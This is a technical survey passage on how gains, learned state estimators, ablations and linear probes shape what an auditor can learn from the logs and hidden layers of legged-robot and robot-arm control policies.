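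Robot arms often follow their target positions more closely than walking robots do. In the public datasets that Bronars and colleagues examined, the arms followed their commands with little lag or overshoot, so a target there is nearly a forecast of the arm's position. The remaining error still matters for precise work. *APEX* (2026) adds a module that corrects the command before it reaches the PD controller, so that the arm follows the policy's original output. The same module would presumably ruin a walking robot's gait by driving the legs to angles they were never supposed to reach.

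### A target that sets both pose and force

With fixed gains, the target has to keep the body in the right pose and also produce the right force. Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, measured how these two jobs interfere. They simulated the bodies of 129 people and trained policies to reproduce both the people's recorded motion and the forces under their feet. The target is the recorded joint angle plus a limited offset that the policy supplies. When the joint is exactly on the recorded path, the torque is approximately

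torque = Kp × offset

so the offset is the policy's only way to produce force there. If the offset cannot exceed some limit α, the largest torque is Kp × α, and Kp must be at least the required torque divided by α. They tested this on a simulated rod that swings into a soft floor, for which the formula gives a minimum of 32 newton-metres per radian. A fixed-gain policy with less stiffness than that could not reproduce the force accurately.

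They compared four kinds of output on the full bodies, using recordings held back from training. The figures below are averages over six activities, from walking to jumping.

| What the policy outputs | Joint-angle error | Correlation with measured vertical force |
|---|---|---|
| Position offset, fixed gains | 2.91° | 0.73 |
| Torque | 4.48° | 0.82 |
| Muscle activation | 7.18° | 0.77 |
| Position offset and gains | 2.28° | 0.80 |

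The fixed-gain policy kept the pose fairly well but did worst on force. It was weakest in standing, where its force correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.64 for torque and 0.56 for learned gains. When both feet are on the ground, the load can be split between them in many ways without changing the motion, so a correct pose doesn't guarantee correct foot forces.

The learned gains were readable. Average ankle stiffness during contact rose almost linearly with the peak force on the foot (a correlation of 0.93). Moment-to-moment changes in the gains also mattered to the behaviour. When Jammot and Özdil replaced the gains with an average schedule and retrained the offsets, the share of simulated episodes that ended without a fall or similar failure dropped from 96.9% to 88.5%, lower than with fixed gains. Jammot and Özdil used no tracking reward, but the limit on the offset probably had a similar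 effect, since a policy that can't move its target far has to raise the gain when it needs a large torque.

Another way to separate the two jobs is to have the policy output a torque alongside the target. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) does this, which allows the joints that drive the robot forward to have very low stiffness, about 10 newton-metres per radian for swinging the thigh and 15 at the knee, compared with 100 at the other hip joints. Even a knee target a full radian from the joint's current position contributes only 15 newton-metres. The feedforward torque may therefore provide most of the force that moves the leg, and a log of targets alone would omit it. This design also has the redundancy that Bogdanovic and colleagues warned about, because training could split the required torque between the target and the feedforward term in many ways.

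### The same demonstrations under different gains

If gains change what a target means, they might also affect how well a policy learns to output it. Bronars and colleagues tested this with their converted demonstrations, in which the targets change with the gains but the arm's movement stays nearly the same. They trained a separate imitation policy for each setting in a grid of gains, on six simulated tasks such as hanging up a mug and unloading a dish rack.

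Soft gains with heavy damping gave the best results on all six tasks. On dishwasher opening, policies with these settings succeeded 70.1% of the time, against 45.6% for the rest of the grid. On block stacking, the figures were 85.1% and 39.0%. The advantage also held on a real Franka arm, where the team collected 100 new demonstrations for each of four extreme settings.

Oddly, the policies that performed best were *less* accurate at predicting the demonstrated targets. The explanation is that a soft joint turns an error in the target into only a small torque, and damping then absorbs much of the resulting motion. For a single joint whose policy makes independent random errors of variance σ², Bronars and colleagues derive

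variance of the joint's position error = σ² × Kp / (2 × Kd)

so halving the stiffness and doubling the damping cuts the variance to a quarter. An auditor who ranked these policies by how accurately they reproduced the demonstrated targets could easily rank them backwards.

Reinforcement learning was much less sensitive to the gains. After the researchers retuned the scale of the policy's outputs for each setting, they found successful policies at all four extremes of stiffness and damping, on seven tasks that included a walking humanoid. The humanoid only had to exceed 40% of the commanded speed to count as successful, which is a lenient standard. Still, the result fits the algebra, since rewarding a policy for doing the task does not by itself single out one set of targets.

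When smooth test commands were sent to the joints, the simulator matched the real arm best under stiff, heavily damped gains, but those gains gave the worst match when a learned policy trained in simulation controlled the arm. On a joint-reaching task, the mean squared difference between simulated and real motion was 0.043 with those gains, against 0.010 for the other settings, mostly because the arm oscillated rapidly. Across all settings, the share of runs with oscillation fell from 21.8% when the policy acted 100 times a second to 5.0% when it acted 10 times a second. An auditor can therefore learn little from a smooth-command test about how the joints will move once the policy reacts to them.

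### Stiff behaviour from soft gains

Bronars and colleagues tried to break the assumed link between a robot's gains and how it responds to a push, in which soft joints yield and stiff ones resist. *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023) makes a version of this claim when it describes the behaviour of a position-based policy as "largely predetermined by the PD gain". Bronars and colleagues gave one policy soft gains, pushed the simulated arm at random during training, and rewarded the policy sharply for staying at a fixed pose. They gave another policy stiff gains, a more forgiving reward and a penalty for abrupt changes in its output.

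Afterwards they pushed the end of the arm with a known force and measured how far it moved. The policy with soft gains held its position about five times more stiffly than the policy with stiffer gains, although its joint controllers were 32 times softer, because it moved its targets to counteract the push.

This result suggests, though the experiments did not test it, that a logged target can differ from the angle a policy is trying to hold. Suppose two policies are each holding a joint at 0 radians, and a steady push displaces each joint by 0.05 radians. The first joint has a Kp of 10, but its policy makes it resist like a spring with a stiffness of 50 newton-metres per radian. That takes 2.5 newton-metres of torque, so the policy has to move the target to −0.20 radians, well past the angle it is trying to hold. The second joint has a Kp of 320, but its policy makes it yield like a spring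 with a stiffness of 10. That takes only 0.5 newton-metres, so the policy has to move the target to 0.048 radians, almost exactly where the push left the joint.

Both policies are holding the joint at zero, the first firmly and the second loosely. A reader who took their targets literally would think that the first was swinging the joint 11 degrees the other way and that the second was letting it stay in a new position. A reader who knows the gains can recover the torque, but predicting how the robot will respond to the next push also requires knowing how the policy changes its targets when the joint moves.

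Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found similar evidence on a humanoid. They trained two policies with the same gains, but applied random forces to the robot's hands while training only one of them. On the real robot, a 4-kilogram load displaced the elbow by 15.5 degrees under the ordinary policy and by 6.6 degrees under the policy trained with random forces. They ran each policy only once, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gains cannot explain the difference because they were the same for both policies.

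### What a reachable target tells an auditor

The hopping experiments show that designers can make a target roughly predict the joint's position at the next step, provided that the policy can also vary its gains. But the formula for the tracking reward implies that if the prediction is accurate, the joint's own sensor will record the same angle a few hundredths of a second later. In normal operation, a log of such targets therefore adds almost nothing to a log of joint positions.

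The commanded joint position is useful when it differs from the measured one. If a knee jams or a foot catches on a step, an investigator can see that the policy commanded one movement and the leg made another. With soft fixed gains, such faults are harder to detect because a large gap between the two positions also appears whenever the leg pushes hard against the ground. The investigator would have to compare the gap with the load the leg should have been carrying.

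Neither kind of target shows why the policy produced it. A humanoid about to fall might bend its knee because its controller estimated the body's speed correctly, because it estimated the speed incorrectly, or because a step was due in the clock signal's cycle. In all three cases, the knee target could be 0.45 radians and the knee could reach it. Telling these cases apart requires experiments that change the policy's inputs.

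## Experiments that add or remove an estimated body state

A policy needs some information about the robot's speed to follow a speed command, but a legged robot's usual sensors don't measure speed. Software can estimate it by adding up the accelerometer's readings, but the small errors in those readings accumulate. It can also estimate speed from the joint sensors, but a slipping foot makes that estimate wrong. If a planted foot moves backwards relative to the body at 1 metre per second, the body must be moving forwards at 1 metre per second. If the foot is instead slipping backwards over the ground at 0.3 metres per second, the same joint readings correspond to a body speed of only 0.7 metres per second.

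*VILENS* (2021), which tracks a robot using cameras, laser scans, inertial sensors and leg motion, reports that on slippery or soft ground this error stays roughly constant for a while and depends on the gait and terrain. Conventional estimators often use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs noisy measurements by their expected errors. Many also need the gait in advance, as Ji and colleagues point out, but a policy that learns its own gait usually can't supply it.

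### An estimator trained alongside the policy

Ji and colleagues replaced the filter with their learned estimator of velocity, foot height and foot contact, and many later designs copy this arrangement. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025), which estimates only velocity and contact, writes the training loss as

loss = |estimated velocity − true velocity|² + |estimated contact − true contact|²

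The true values come from the simulator. After each batch of simulated walking, the reward updates the policy and the loss updates the estimator. The physical robot needs only the trained estimator and its ordinary sensors.

Ji and colleagues' policy also receives the estimator's inputs, so the estimate can help only if the estimator learns a calculation from true values that the policy would learn less well from reward alone.

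To find out which estimates help, Ji and colleagues trained each version of the controller four times. The total reward was 4.72 with estimates of velocity, contact and foot height, 4.56 without velocity, and 4.46 without any estimates. Removing contact barely changed the reward (4.71). Removing foot height raised it slightly, to 4.73, but the robot scored worse on lifting its feet. Replacing the named estimates with 11 unlabelled numbers gave 4.44, no better than having no estimator.

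They conclude that linear velocity is crucial for learning to walk, which seems too strong. In simulation, the policy without any estimates still followed forward speed commands of up to 3.5 metres per second with a typical error of 0.17, against 0.11 with the full estimator. It must have been getting speed information from the raw readings. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) likewise says that a policy network inferred the robot's linear velocity from its other inputs.

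The estimates may also differ from what their names suggest. The "foot height" estimate relies on even ground, so on a staircase it may not be the height above the step. On the real robot, the contact estimate lagged behind the actual footfall by 0.04 seconds, which an investigator would have to allow for when lining up a log with a video.

### Why an estimator's accuracy depends on the policy

Ji and colleagues also trained the two networks one after the other. They trained a policy on true velocities, then trained an estimator on that policy's movements and replaced the true velocities with its output. In simulation, this estimator's error in forward velocity was 0.060 metres per second, compared with 0.024 when the networks trained together, and the robot followed commands less accurately. They hypothesize that a policy trained with an estimator learns to avoid states in which the estimator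 is unreliable. Another possible reason is that an estimator trained from the start is trained on a much wider range of movements.

If the hypothesis is right, someone who checks the estimator alone can underestimate or overestimate its error. Logs of normal walking would give a low error partly because the policy avoids states that are hard to estimate, but a shove or an unfamiliar floor could put the robot in one. A test on arbitrary movements would give a high error because it includes states that the robot rarely enters. Retraining the policy would also invalidate the result.

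Some designers now adapt the policy to its estimator. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) first trains a four-legged robot's policy with the true force from the payload, then continues training it with the estimated force instead.

On the physical Mini Cheetah, the error in estimated forward velocity was 0.107 metres per second on normal ground and 0.121 on a plate made slippery with boric acid powder. Both errors were more than four times the error in simulation, although the real test used sudden commands and the simulated error was measured only during steady motion. A Kalman filter on the same robot was more accurate, with forward errors of 0.078 and 0.053. Even so, this policy followed commands better than a policy trained on true velocities that used the Kalman filter on the real robot.

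Ji and colleagues suppose that inputs that bypass the estimator, such as the recent history of the joints, reduce the effect of estimation errors. On the slippery plate, the forward tracking error was 0.287 metres per second with the estimator and 0.289 without it, though the estimator helped more with sideways motion (0.218 against 0.262). An investigator who found a large error in this robot's logged estimate of forward velocity couldn't assume that it caused a fall.

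### A named velocity beside unnamed numbers

Nahrendra, Yu and Myung (2023), in *DreamWaQ*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 to walk over rough ground without cameras. One network, the encoder, reads a short history of sensor readings and produces an estimated velocity and a *latent vector*, a list of numbers to which nobody has given a meaning. The policy receives both, along with the current sensor readings. The encoder's loss has three parts:

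loss = velocity error² + error² in predicting the next sensor readings + β × penalty on the latent vector

The prediction task trains the encoder to store whatever helps forecast the next readings, which may include the slope or slipperiness of the ground. The penalty, weighted by the constant β, keeps the latent vector close to a standard random distribution.

A reader of the log can interpret the velocity but not the latent vector. The loss doesn't prevent the latent vector from also encoding the velocity, so the policy may get it from there too. However, the policy has less direct access to raw sensor readings than the Mini Cheetah's. It receives only the current readings, so any information from earlier ones has to come through the encoder.

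Poor estimates early in training can hold back the policy, so it sometimes receives the true velocity instead. The probability of using the estimate is

p = 1 − tanh(standard deviation of rewards / mean reward)

where the rewards come from many simulated robots in varied conditions. When the ratio is 1, the policy trains on the estimate about 24% of the time. When the robots perform more evenly and the ratio falls to 0.1, this rises to 90%.

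Nahrendra and colleagues compared this design with one modelled on Ji and colleagues' estimator, which passes on a named state without a latent vector. In simulation, the robot withstood random pushes of up to 1.12 metres per second with the latent vector and 0.87 without it. During random walks, it stayed up for 95% of the allotted 30 minutes with the vector and 81% without it. Although people can't read the latent vector, adding it also made the velocity estimate more accurate. The estimator without it misjudged velocity badly when the robot stumbled on stairs, which is when an accident investigator would most want to read the estimate.

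### Six versions of a humanoid policy

In *Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2024), Wang, Wei and colleagues asked which estimates matter most for Wukong-IV, a humanoid 1.4 metres tall. They trained a policy that received estimates of velocity, body height and a map of the ground height around the feet, along with a latent vector. They then ran a *saliency test*, which measures how strongly each input influences the output.

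Their method, called integrated gradients, moves the inputs in 25 steps from a neutral value, usually zero, to their actual values. It adds up each input's effect on the joint targets along the way. If a target were 0.3 times the velocity, a velocity of 1 metre per second would score 0.3. They took the absolute value of each score, removed scores below the overall average, and averaged the rest within each group of inputs.

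Velocity received 0.845 of the total importance. The ground map came second, and body height and the latent vector received little. The score is an average per number, so it understates the importance of a group such as the latent vector, which spreads its influence over many numbers. Without the signs, we can't tell whether a higher estimated velocity makes the robot slow down, as it should, or speed up.

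Wang and colleagues then trained six policies with each of six sets of estimates. They measured how well the robot followed speed commands and how often it crossed each of four kinds of terrain in 20 attempts.

| What the policy receives besides sensor readings | Velocity error, simulated (m/s) | Velocity error, real (m/s) | Stairs | Slope | Metal bars | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity only | 0.225 | 0.240 | 75% | 85% | 70% | 95% |
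| Velocity and latent vector | 0.223 | 0.267 | 75% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Velocity and ground map (the two top-ranked estimates) | 0.233 | 0.255 | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| All estimates and latent vector | 0.226 | 0.227 | 70% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Body height and latent vector | 0.389 | 0.395 | 10% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Latent vector only | 0.434 | 0.392 | 25% | 75% | 50% | 90% |

Policies without a velocity estimate did much worse at following commands and climbing stairs. They had difficulty reaching high forward speeds, and the policy with only a latent vector kept its trunk steady in simulation largely by moving less. Wang and colleagues infer that a policy does not easily learn to encode velocity in its latent vector without being trained on the true value.

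The policy with velocity and the ground map did better than the one with velocity and a latent vector, but only by one success in 20 attempts on the stairs and one in 20 on the slope. The latent vector scored low in the saliency ranking, yet adding it to velocity raised the number of successes over metal bars from 14 in 20 attempts to all 20.

Total reward reflected almost none of this. The six groups' final rewards differed by at most 3%, and the policy with body height and a latent vector had the second-highest reward even though it failed on the stairs 18 times out of 20.

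### Estimators on newer robots

Designers still use learned estimators where conventional ones work poorly. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 to keep moving after one or two legs fail. Conventional estimators make assumptions about contact that don't hold when the robot drags its body along the ground, so a network estimates its velocity instead. A second network classifies the failure, and its output determines which of several specialised networks controls the legs. The failure label therefore affects the action by construction, whereas the velocity estimate is one input among many. They don't report the velocity estimator's errors or any results without it, so we can't tell from the experiments how much it contributed.

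*Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) reports forward velocity errors of 0.11 to 0.17 metres per second for six controllers on a real ANYmal C. These errors are relative to the manufacturer's own estimator, so they measure how far two estimates disagree. In *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid's velocity estimate was least accurate just after the robot started moving and improved once it walked steadily. An average over a long walk would therefore hide the larger errors during rapid changes.

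An estimator can also make a robot worse on some terrain. For *RAIWAY*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a two-legged robot with 20-inch wheels for feet and tested four main controller designs on a 16-centimetre step and a rocky course. Adding an estimator to the basic policy increased the number of stable climbs from 5 to 14 out of 20, but cut the average distance covered on the rocks from 69% of the course to 39%. Adding a latent vector describing wheel contact instead gave 14 stable climbs and 83% of the rocky course, and adding both gave 20 climbs and 95%.

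In a later simulation, eight of the estimator's ten outputs had larger errors on rocky ground. Nam and colleagues conclude that the policy acted on these estimates, so their errors affected its actions. This is stronger evidence than a drop in reward that the policy depends on the estimates, because the harm appeared where the estimates were bad. But each design was run only five times on the rocks, and the results varied widely (with the estimator alone, runs covered 5% to 65% of the course).

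In one outdoor run of the full design, a wheel spun against a rock, and parts of the latent vector changed shortly before the wheel-slip estimate did. Someone watching only that estimate would have noticed the event later than the policy could have detected it.

### Changing the estimate while the robot walks

Most of these experiments are *ablations*, in which researchers remove a component, retrain the controller and compare the results. An ablation can show that an estimate helped a policy learn or perform, but not that the finished policy uses the estimate as a velocity, because the retrained policy may have found another way to walk. Estimates can even help training when the policy never receives them, as in Pan and colleagues' walking policy.

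A direct test is to add an error to the estimate while the robot walks. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) did this in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* for a practical reason. Their four-legged Laikago drifted sideways when told to step in place because its Kalman filter gave a biased velocity, so they added an offset to cancel the bias. They found they could also steer the robot with the offset, although nobody had trained it to respond this way. When they added a positive offset to the sideways velocity, the robot moved in the negative direction at a matching speed, which brought the velocity reported to the policy back to zero.

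A faithful velocity should behave this way, but Xie, Da and colleagues mention the behavior only in passing and give no measurements. The policy had trained on true velocities and had no history of sensor readings from which to estimate velocity itself, so it would be expected to depend on the velocity input. In simulation, policies trained without velocity input could resist only about half as much sideways push (22 newtons versus 43), and the real robot often fell sideways when running them.

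There seems to be no comparable published test on a *learned* velocity estimator, although research on adversarial attacks against walking policies may contain one. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) comes fairly close. It replaces whole blocks of a humanoid policy's inputs at 252 recorded moments and measures how much the action changes, but it replaces all 82 body readings and commands together as a single block.

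A simple model shows what such a test could measure. Suppose a policy judges its speed by combining the estimate, with weight w, and its own reading of the raw sensors, with weight 1 − w. If an auditor adds an offset b to the estimate, the robot settles at the speed v where the combined value equals the command c:

w × (v + b) + (1 − w) × v = c, so v = c − w × b

With an offset of 0.2 metres per second, a robot that slows down by the same amount relies entirely on the estimate (w = 1). One that slows down by 0.05 metres per second gets three quarters of its speed information from other sources. The Laikago's response corresponds to a weight of about 1. The Mini Cheetah's weight is unknown, but the robot's tolerance of estimation errors suggests the weight could be well below 1.

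The weight a policy gives an estimate can also change with training, even if the estimate keeps the same name and place in the log. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a policy for a dancing humanoid that followed a drifting estimate of its position on the real robot, moved sideways and sometimes fell. A replacement policy, trained with lasting errors in that estimate, learned to give it less weight. In simulation, the replacement strayed 0.52 to 0.62 metres from its intended position, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 metres for later versions trained without those errors, but on the real robot it performed better than the original. An auditor's finding that the original policy followed its position estimate would therefore not have held for the replacement.

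A low weight on the velocity estimate would be harder to interpret in a design like DreamWaQ. If changing the estimate barely affected the robot, the policy might be getting velocity from the raw sensors or from a copy in the latent vector instead. Finding such a copy would require searching the vector's unlabelled values.

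## Reading physical quantities out of hidden layers

A researcher would fit a probe to search DreamWaQ's latent vector for a copy of the robot's velocity. Fitting the probe requires only recordings of the network's activity and the true velocity at each moment.

### How a linear probe works

The researcher first freezes the trained policy, so that its internal numbers no longer change, and runs it in a simulator. At every control step, the software records the activity h of one hidden layer, a list of perhaps 128 numbers, and the true value y of the quantity, such as forward velocity. The probe predicts that value from a weighted sum of the activity:

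ŷ = w · h + b

*Ridge regression* finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ × |w|²

The first term is the probe's squared error over all recorded steps. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the recording. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researcher chooses it by trying several values.

The researcher then runs the policy in environments that played no part in the fitting and scores the probe there:

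R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average true value in the test data. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts ȳ scores 0. The fitting and test data need to come from separate environments because a walking robot barely changes in 20 milliseconds. If neighbouring time steps from one walk appeared in both sets, the probe could score well by memorising the walk.

R² measures the error relative to how much the quantity varies. If a robot's forward velocity has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, an R² of 0.76 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24 metres per second. That is more than twice the error of the Mini Cheetah's estimator on normal ground.

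### What a score has to beat

A walking policy receives the joint positions as inputs. Its first layer mixes them with the other inputs, so a probe could probably recover them from almost any network, trained or not. A high probe score for a knee angle is therefore very weak evidence that the policy learned anything about knees.

Body velocity is an imperfect test even though no sensor measures it, because the policy receives the *commanded* velocity. Suppose the commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1 metre per second, and the robot follows them with an independent random error of 0.2. A probe that used only the command would score 0.89, even if the network had computed nothing about how the robot was actually moving. To rule this out, a researcher can fit the same probe to the raw inputs and see how much the hidden layer adds, or probe for the difference between the actual and commanded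 velocities. Language researchers have the same problem, since a probe for a word's grammatical category may only be detecting which word it is (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026).

A flexible probe can also learn the answer by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed fitting the probe a second time to random labels, which it can only memorise. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else.

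Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes at similar accuracy when labelling parts of speech. But a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) constructed such a case by applying a reversible nonlinear function to the state of a simulated cart and pole. A linear probe did poorly, while a nonlinear one recovered the state perfectly.

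They also probed three *world models*, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, on simple simulated machines. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets. For positions, the error was 0–7% in most conditions, and for velocities 3–22%. Velocity was especially hard to recover when the model received only images, since a single image doesn't show velocity.

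Baselines can greatly change how a probe's score should be interpreted. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) probed several frozen vision-language-action models for whether a robot arm would eventually complete its task. The features of one model, π0.5, gave an R² of 0.74, against 0.20 for the arm's proprioception. But a random projection, which mixes its inputs using untrained weights, scored 0.56, and DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, scored 0.69. Most of what the probe found was evidently available to any network that processes the images well.

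Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the probe was merely detecting the task or the elapsed time. When they compared two moments from the same task at the same time step, the probe still picked the more promising one about 92% of the time. Shuffling the labels reduced its accuracy to chance.

Some papers give no score for how accurately physical quantities can be read from hidden layers. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) colours a two-dimensional map of its network's hidden states by forward velocity and finds a smooth gradient. The gradient is a good reason to fit a probe, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how large the probe's errors would be.

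### SleepWalking: predictions used only in training

Pan and colleagues probed their walking policy, SWAQ, layer by layer. It controls a humanoid that has no cameras and has to detect stairs by stumbling into them. The policy's memory holds 256 numbers and feeds a layer called the *trunk*, which splits into an action branch and a prediction branch. The action branch has hidden layers of 256 and 128 numbers and outputs the joint targets. The prediction branch, used only during training, outputs the body's linear velocity, the 50 sensor readings without their noise, and the height of the ground at 54 points.

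All these predictions are for the next control step. Reconstructing the current values would mainly train the network to keep them readable, whereas predicting the next ones also requires information about how the robot and the ground will interact. The training loss is

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × |W × (true values − predicted values)|²

where W puts the different quantities on comparable scales and λ weights the whole term. The prediction error doesn't directly adjust the action branch.

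Pan and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, when predictions are accurate, the best possible policy using this memory earns almost as much reward as a comparable policy given the true values. The shortfall grows at most with the square root of the prediction error. The theorem compares the best possible policies, so it doesn't show how the trained policy uses its memory.

After training, they fitted ridge probes to the trunk and to both hidden layers of the action branch, using separate environments for fitting and testing. They probed for the true value of each quantity and, separately, for the network's own reconstruction of it. These are the R² scores at the last hidden layer before the joint targets:

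| Quantity | True value | Network's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Body linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Body rotation rate | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Ground height scan | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |

High scores at the trunk would be unsurprising, because training shaped the trunk to make these predictions possible. Pan and colleagues therefore reasonably stress that the information is still readable two layers later, in a branch trained only on the walking task. However, a wide layer can pass on most of the information it receives even with random weights. Scores from an untrained action branch would help separate what training preserved from what any such branch would pass on, and scores from the raw inputs would show how much of the 0.76 comes from the velocity command.

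The near-perfect score for the previous action may be almost guaranteed by how the targets are defined. In the training targets, the "previous action" at the next step is the action the policy is choosing now, which the output layer computes from the probed layer. If the probe used the same timing, it only had to learn the same mapping as the output layer.

### When the network's estimate is wrong

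For every quantity in the table, the last hidden layer predicts the network's own reconstruction better than it predicts the true value. An accident investigator would want to know what the network had inferred, since a policy can act only on the information it has. If a robot trips on a stair because its memory still indicates flat ground, the mistaken reconstruction, rather than the stair's true height, might explain why it lifted its foot so little.

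Pan and colleagues traced one such mistake in simulation. When the humanoid's left foot first hit the front of a step, the true forward slope was about 0.3 radians, but the reconstruction gave 0.175 and a nearly flat map. The reconstructed slope then overshot, and 0.42 seconds after the impact it was more than 0.5 radians. A coherent staircase appeared in the map 0.1 seconds later. After a second, with the left foot resting on the first step, the slope was approaching the true value. An investigator reading the reconstruction would see an error that lasted for dozens of control steps.

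However, the higher scores for reconstructions have a simpler explanation. The network computes both the reconstruction and the action branch's activity from the same trunk, whereas the true terrain includes steps that the robot hasn't touched yet. A probe would therefore predict the reconstruction more accurately even if the policy made no use of the terrain. Squared-error training also smooths the reconstruction. If the ground ahead is equally likely to be at 0 or 20 centimetres, the prediction with the lowest expected error is 10. The 0.92 for the height scan is good evidence that information behind the mistaken map is still present near the output, but not that the map determines how high the robot lifts its feet.

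In another test, the team fed the predicted sensor readings back into the policy in place of real ones for 50 control steps. The imagined robot kept climbing with alternating legs when the test started from steady stair climbing, but ended in a badly unbalanced pose when it started just after the first impact. The team warns that this result does not forecast a fall, because the prediction errors accumulate in a way that they don't during real walking, and an operator watching these predictions would need the same warning.

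### The comparison with DreamWaQ

SWAQ's designers compared it with DreamWaQ to support their claim that a policy doesn't need an explicit estimate among its inputs. Both learned on the same simulated humanoid, with the same reward and a course that became harder as the robots succeeded. SWAQ reached an average terrain level of 5.54, against 4.82 for DreamWaQ, and needed 44% fewer multiplications per control step. A policy that received the true ground heights reached 5.89.

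But SWAQ was worse at following speed commands. Its forward velocity error over the last 100 training rounds was 0.567, compared with 0.485 for DreamWaQ, the lowest of the five policies compared. Harder terrain may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, because the policy with true ground heights reached the hardest terrain and still had a slightly lower error (0.557) than SWAQ. Passing an explicit velocity to the policy may help it control velocity.

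The predictions helped SWAQ learn. When the team retrained it without them, it earned less reward, did not reach terrain as difficult, and followed speed commands less well. Removing only the terrain predictions or only the robot-state predictions reduced performance less. Like the ablations of estimators, these results don't show how the finished policy uses any particular quantity.

Pan and colleagues concede that explicit interfaces may still be valuable where someone needs calibrated outputs, interpretability or independent verification, all of which an auditor needs. They also suggest comparing reconstruction errors in simulation with those on the real robot, for signals that sensors can measure, to detect where the simulator is unrealistic. Nobody has yet tested whether this method would be reliable.

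### Gait phases and single neurons

Some researchers look for structure in a gait instead of a physical quantity chosen in advance. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) studied HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors that moves in a vertical plane. They recorded 5,000 steps of a trained policy and placed the robot's states (its posture and velocities) on a two-dimensional map. They then tried grouping neighbouring states into 2 to 20 clusters and kept the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict.

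Ten clusters worked best, and they correspond to recognisable phases such as flight, landing on the front leg and pulling in the rear leg. The robot followed either a short cycle of six phases or a longer one of ten. The two cycles split at phase 5, when the robot is in the air. From there it returned to the start in 276 of 546 steps and entered the longer cycle in 244. In the longer cycle it leaned further back, landed again and made an extra jump.

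For each phase, they fitted a simple model that predicts the motor torques as a sum of separate effects, one for each state variable. The models' R² ranged from 0.61 to 0.90. When the robot was about to take the longer route, the torques depended more strongly on how fast its body was pitching. Averaging over the whole run could easily hide this difference.

Yasui and colleagues describe the phases as something the policy acquired internally, but their evidence does not show this. The clusters come from the robot's movements, not from activity inside the network. The policy also has no memory and receives the whole posture at every step, so it could produce a regular gait by reacting to each posture, without computing anything that corresponds to a phase.

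In an earlier study, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the robot's state. Each path through the tree is a readable rule, such as "back thigh angle below one threshold and front shin velocity above another". A second model inferred the rule from the neuron's activity alone, so a person could use it when the true state was unavailable.

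In a small HalfCheetah policy, one neuron followed the phases of the gait. Another was most active when the robot touched down too early or began to flip forward. To score whole networks, they measured *disentanglement*, the extent to which different neurons handle different rules. Their most useful measure takes each rule, finds the two neurons that carry the most information about it, and computes

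(information in the best neuron − information in the second best) / uncertainty about the rule

with a correction for rules that overlap. The average over all rules was 0.216 for neural circuit policies, a compact recurrent design, and between 0.145 and 0.188 for five other designs. The neural circuit policies also needed fewer rules per neuron, about four instead of nearly six. These scores describe how tidily a network's activity can be summarised. A neuron that reliably signals a trip would score well even if the layers after it ignored the signal.

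### An instruction that the controller encodes but does not follow

In one experiment on robot arms, the controllers encoded information that they nearly always acted against. *Encoded but Not in Control* tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict how the scene will change, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The task was to pick up a named grocery item and put it in a basket. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed only the name, to that of another object the arm could see and reach.

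In simulation, the models targeted the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the newly requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 completed the task with the original object 74.2% of the time and with the new one 5.8% of the time. The figures for GR00T were 90.8% and 3.3%.

Yet linear probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. The researchers averaged each layer's activity over the words of the instruction and tested the probes on held-out combinations of scene and object. There were 60 combinations in simulation and 36 in the real world. Because the instruction contains the object's name, this is much like decoding a joint angle from a network that receives joint angles. The result does rule out the explanation that the network had lost the name by the time it chose an action.

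The team also followed the instruction's effect on the action itself. These models start with random numbers and refine them into a sequence of movements over 4 to 10 passes, each through 18 to 32 layers. Normally the output readout acts only on the last layer. The researchers applied it after every layer, a method they call an *action lens*:

estimated action = current noisy action + step size × readout(hidden activity)

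Unlike a probe, the action lens has no new weights to fit, so it can't learn the answer by itself. But the earlier layers weren't trained for this readout, and the paper treats the estimates as diagnostic rather than calibrated forecasts of the movement.

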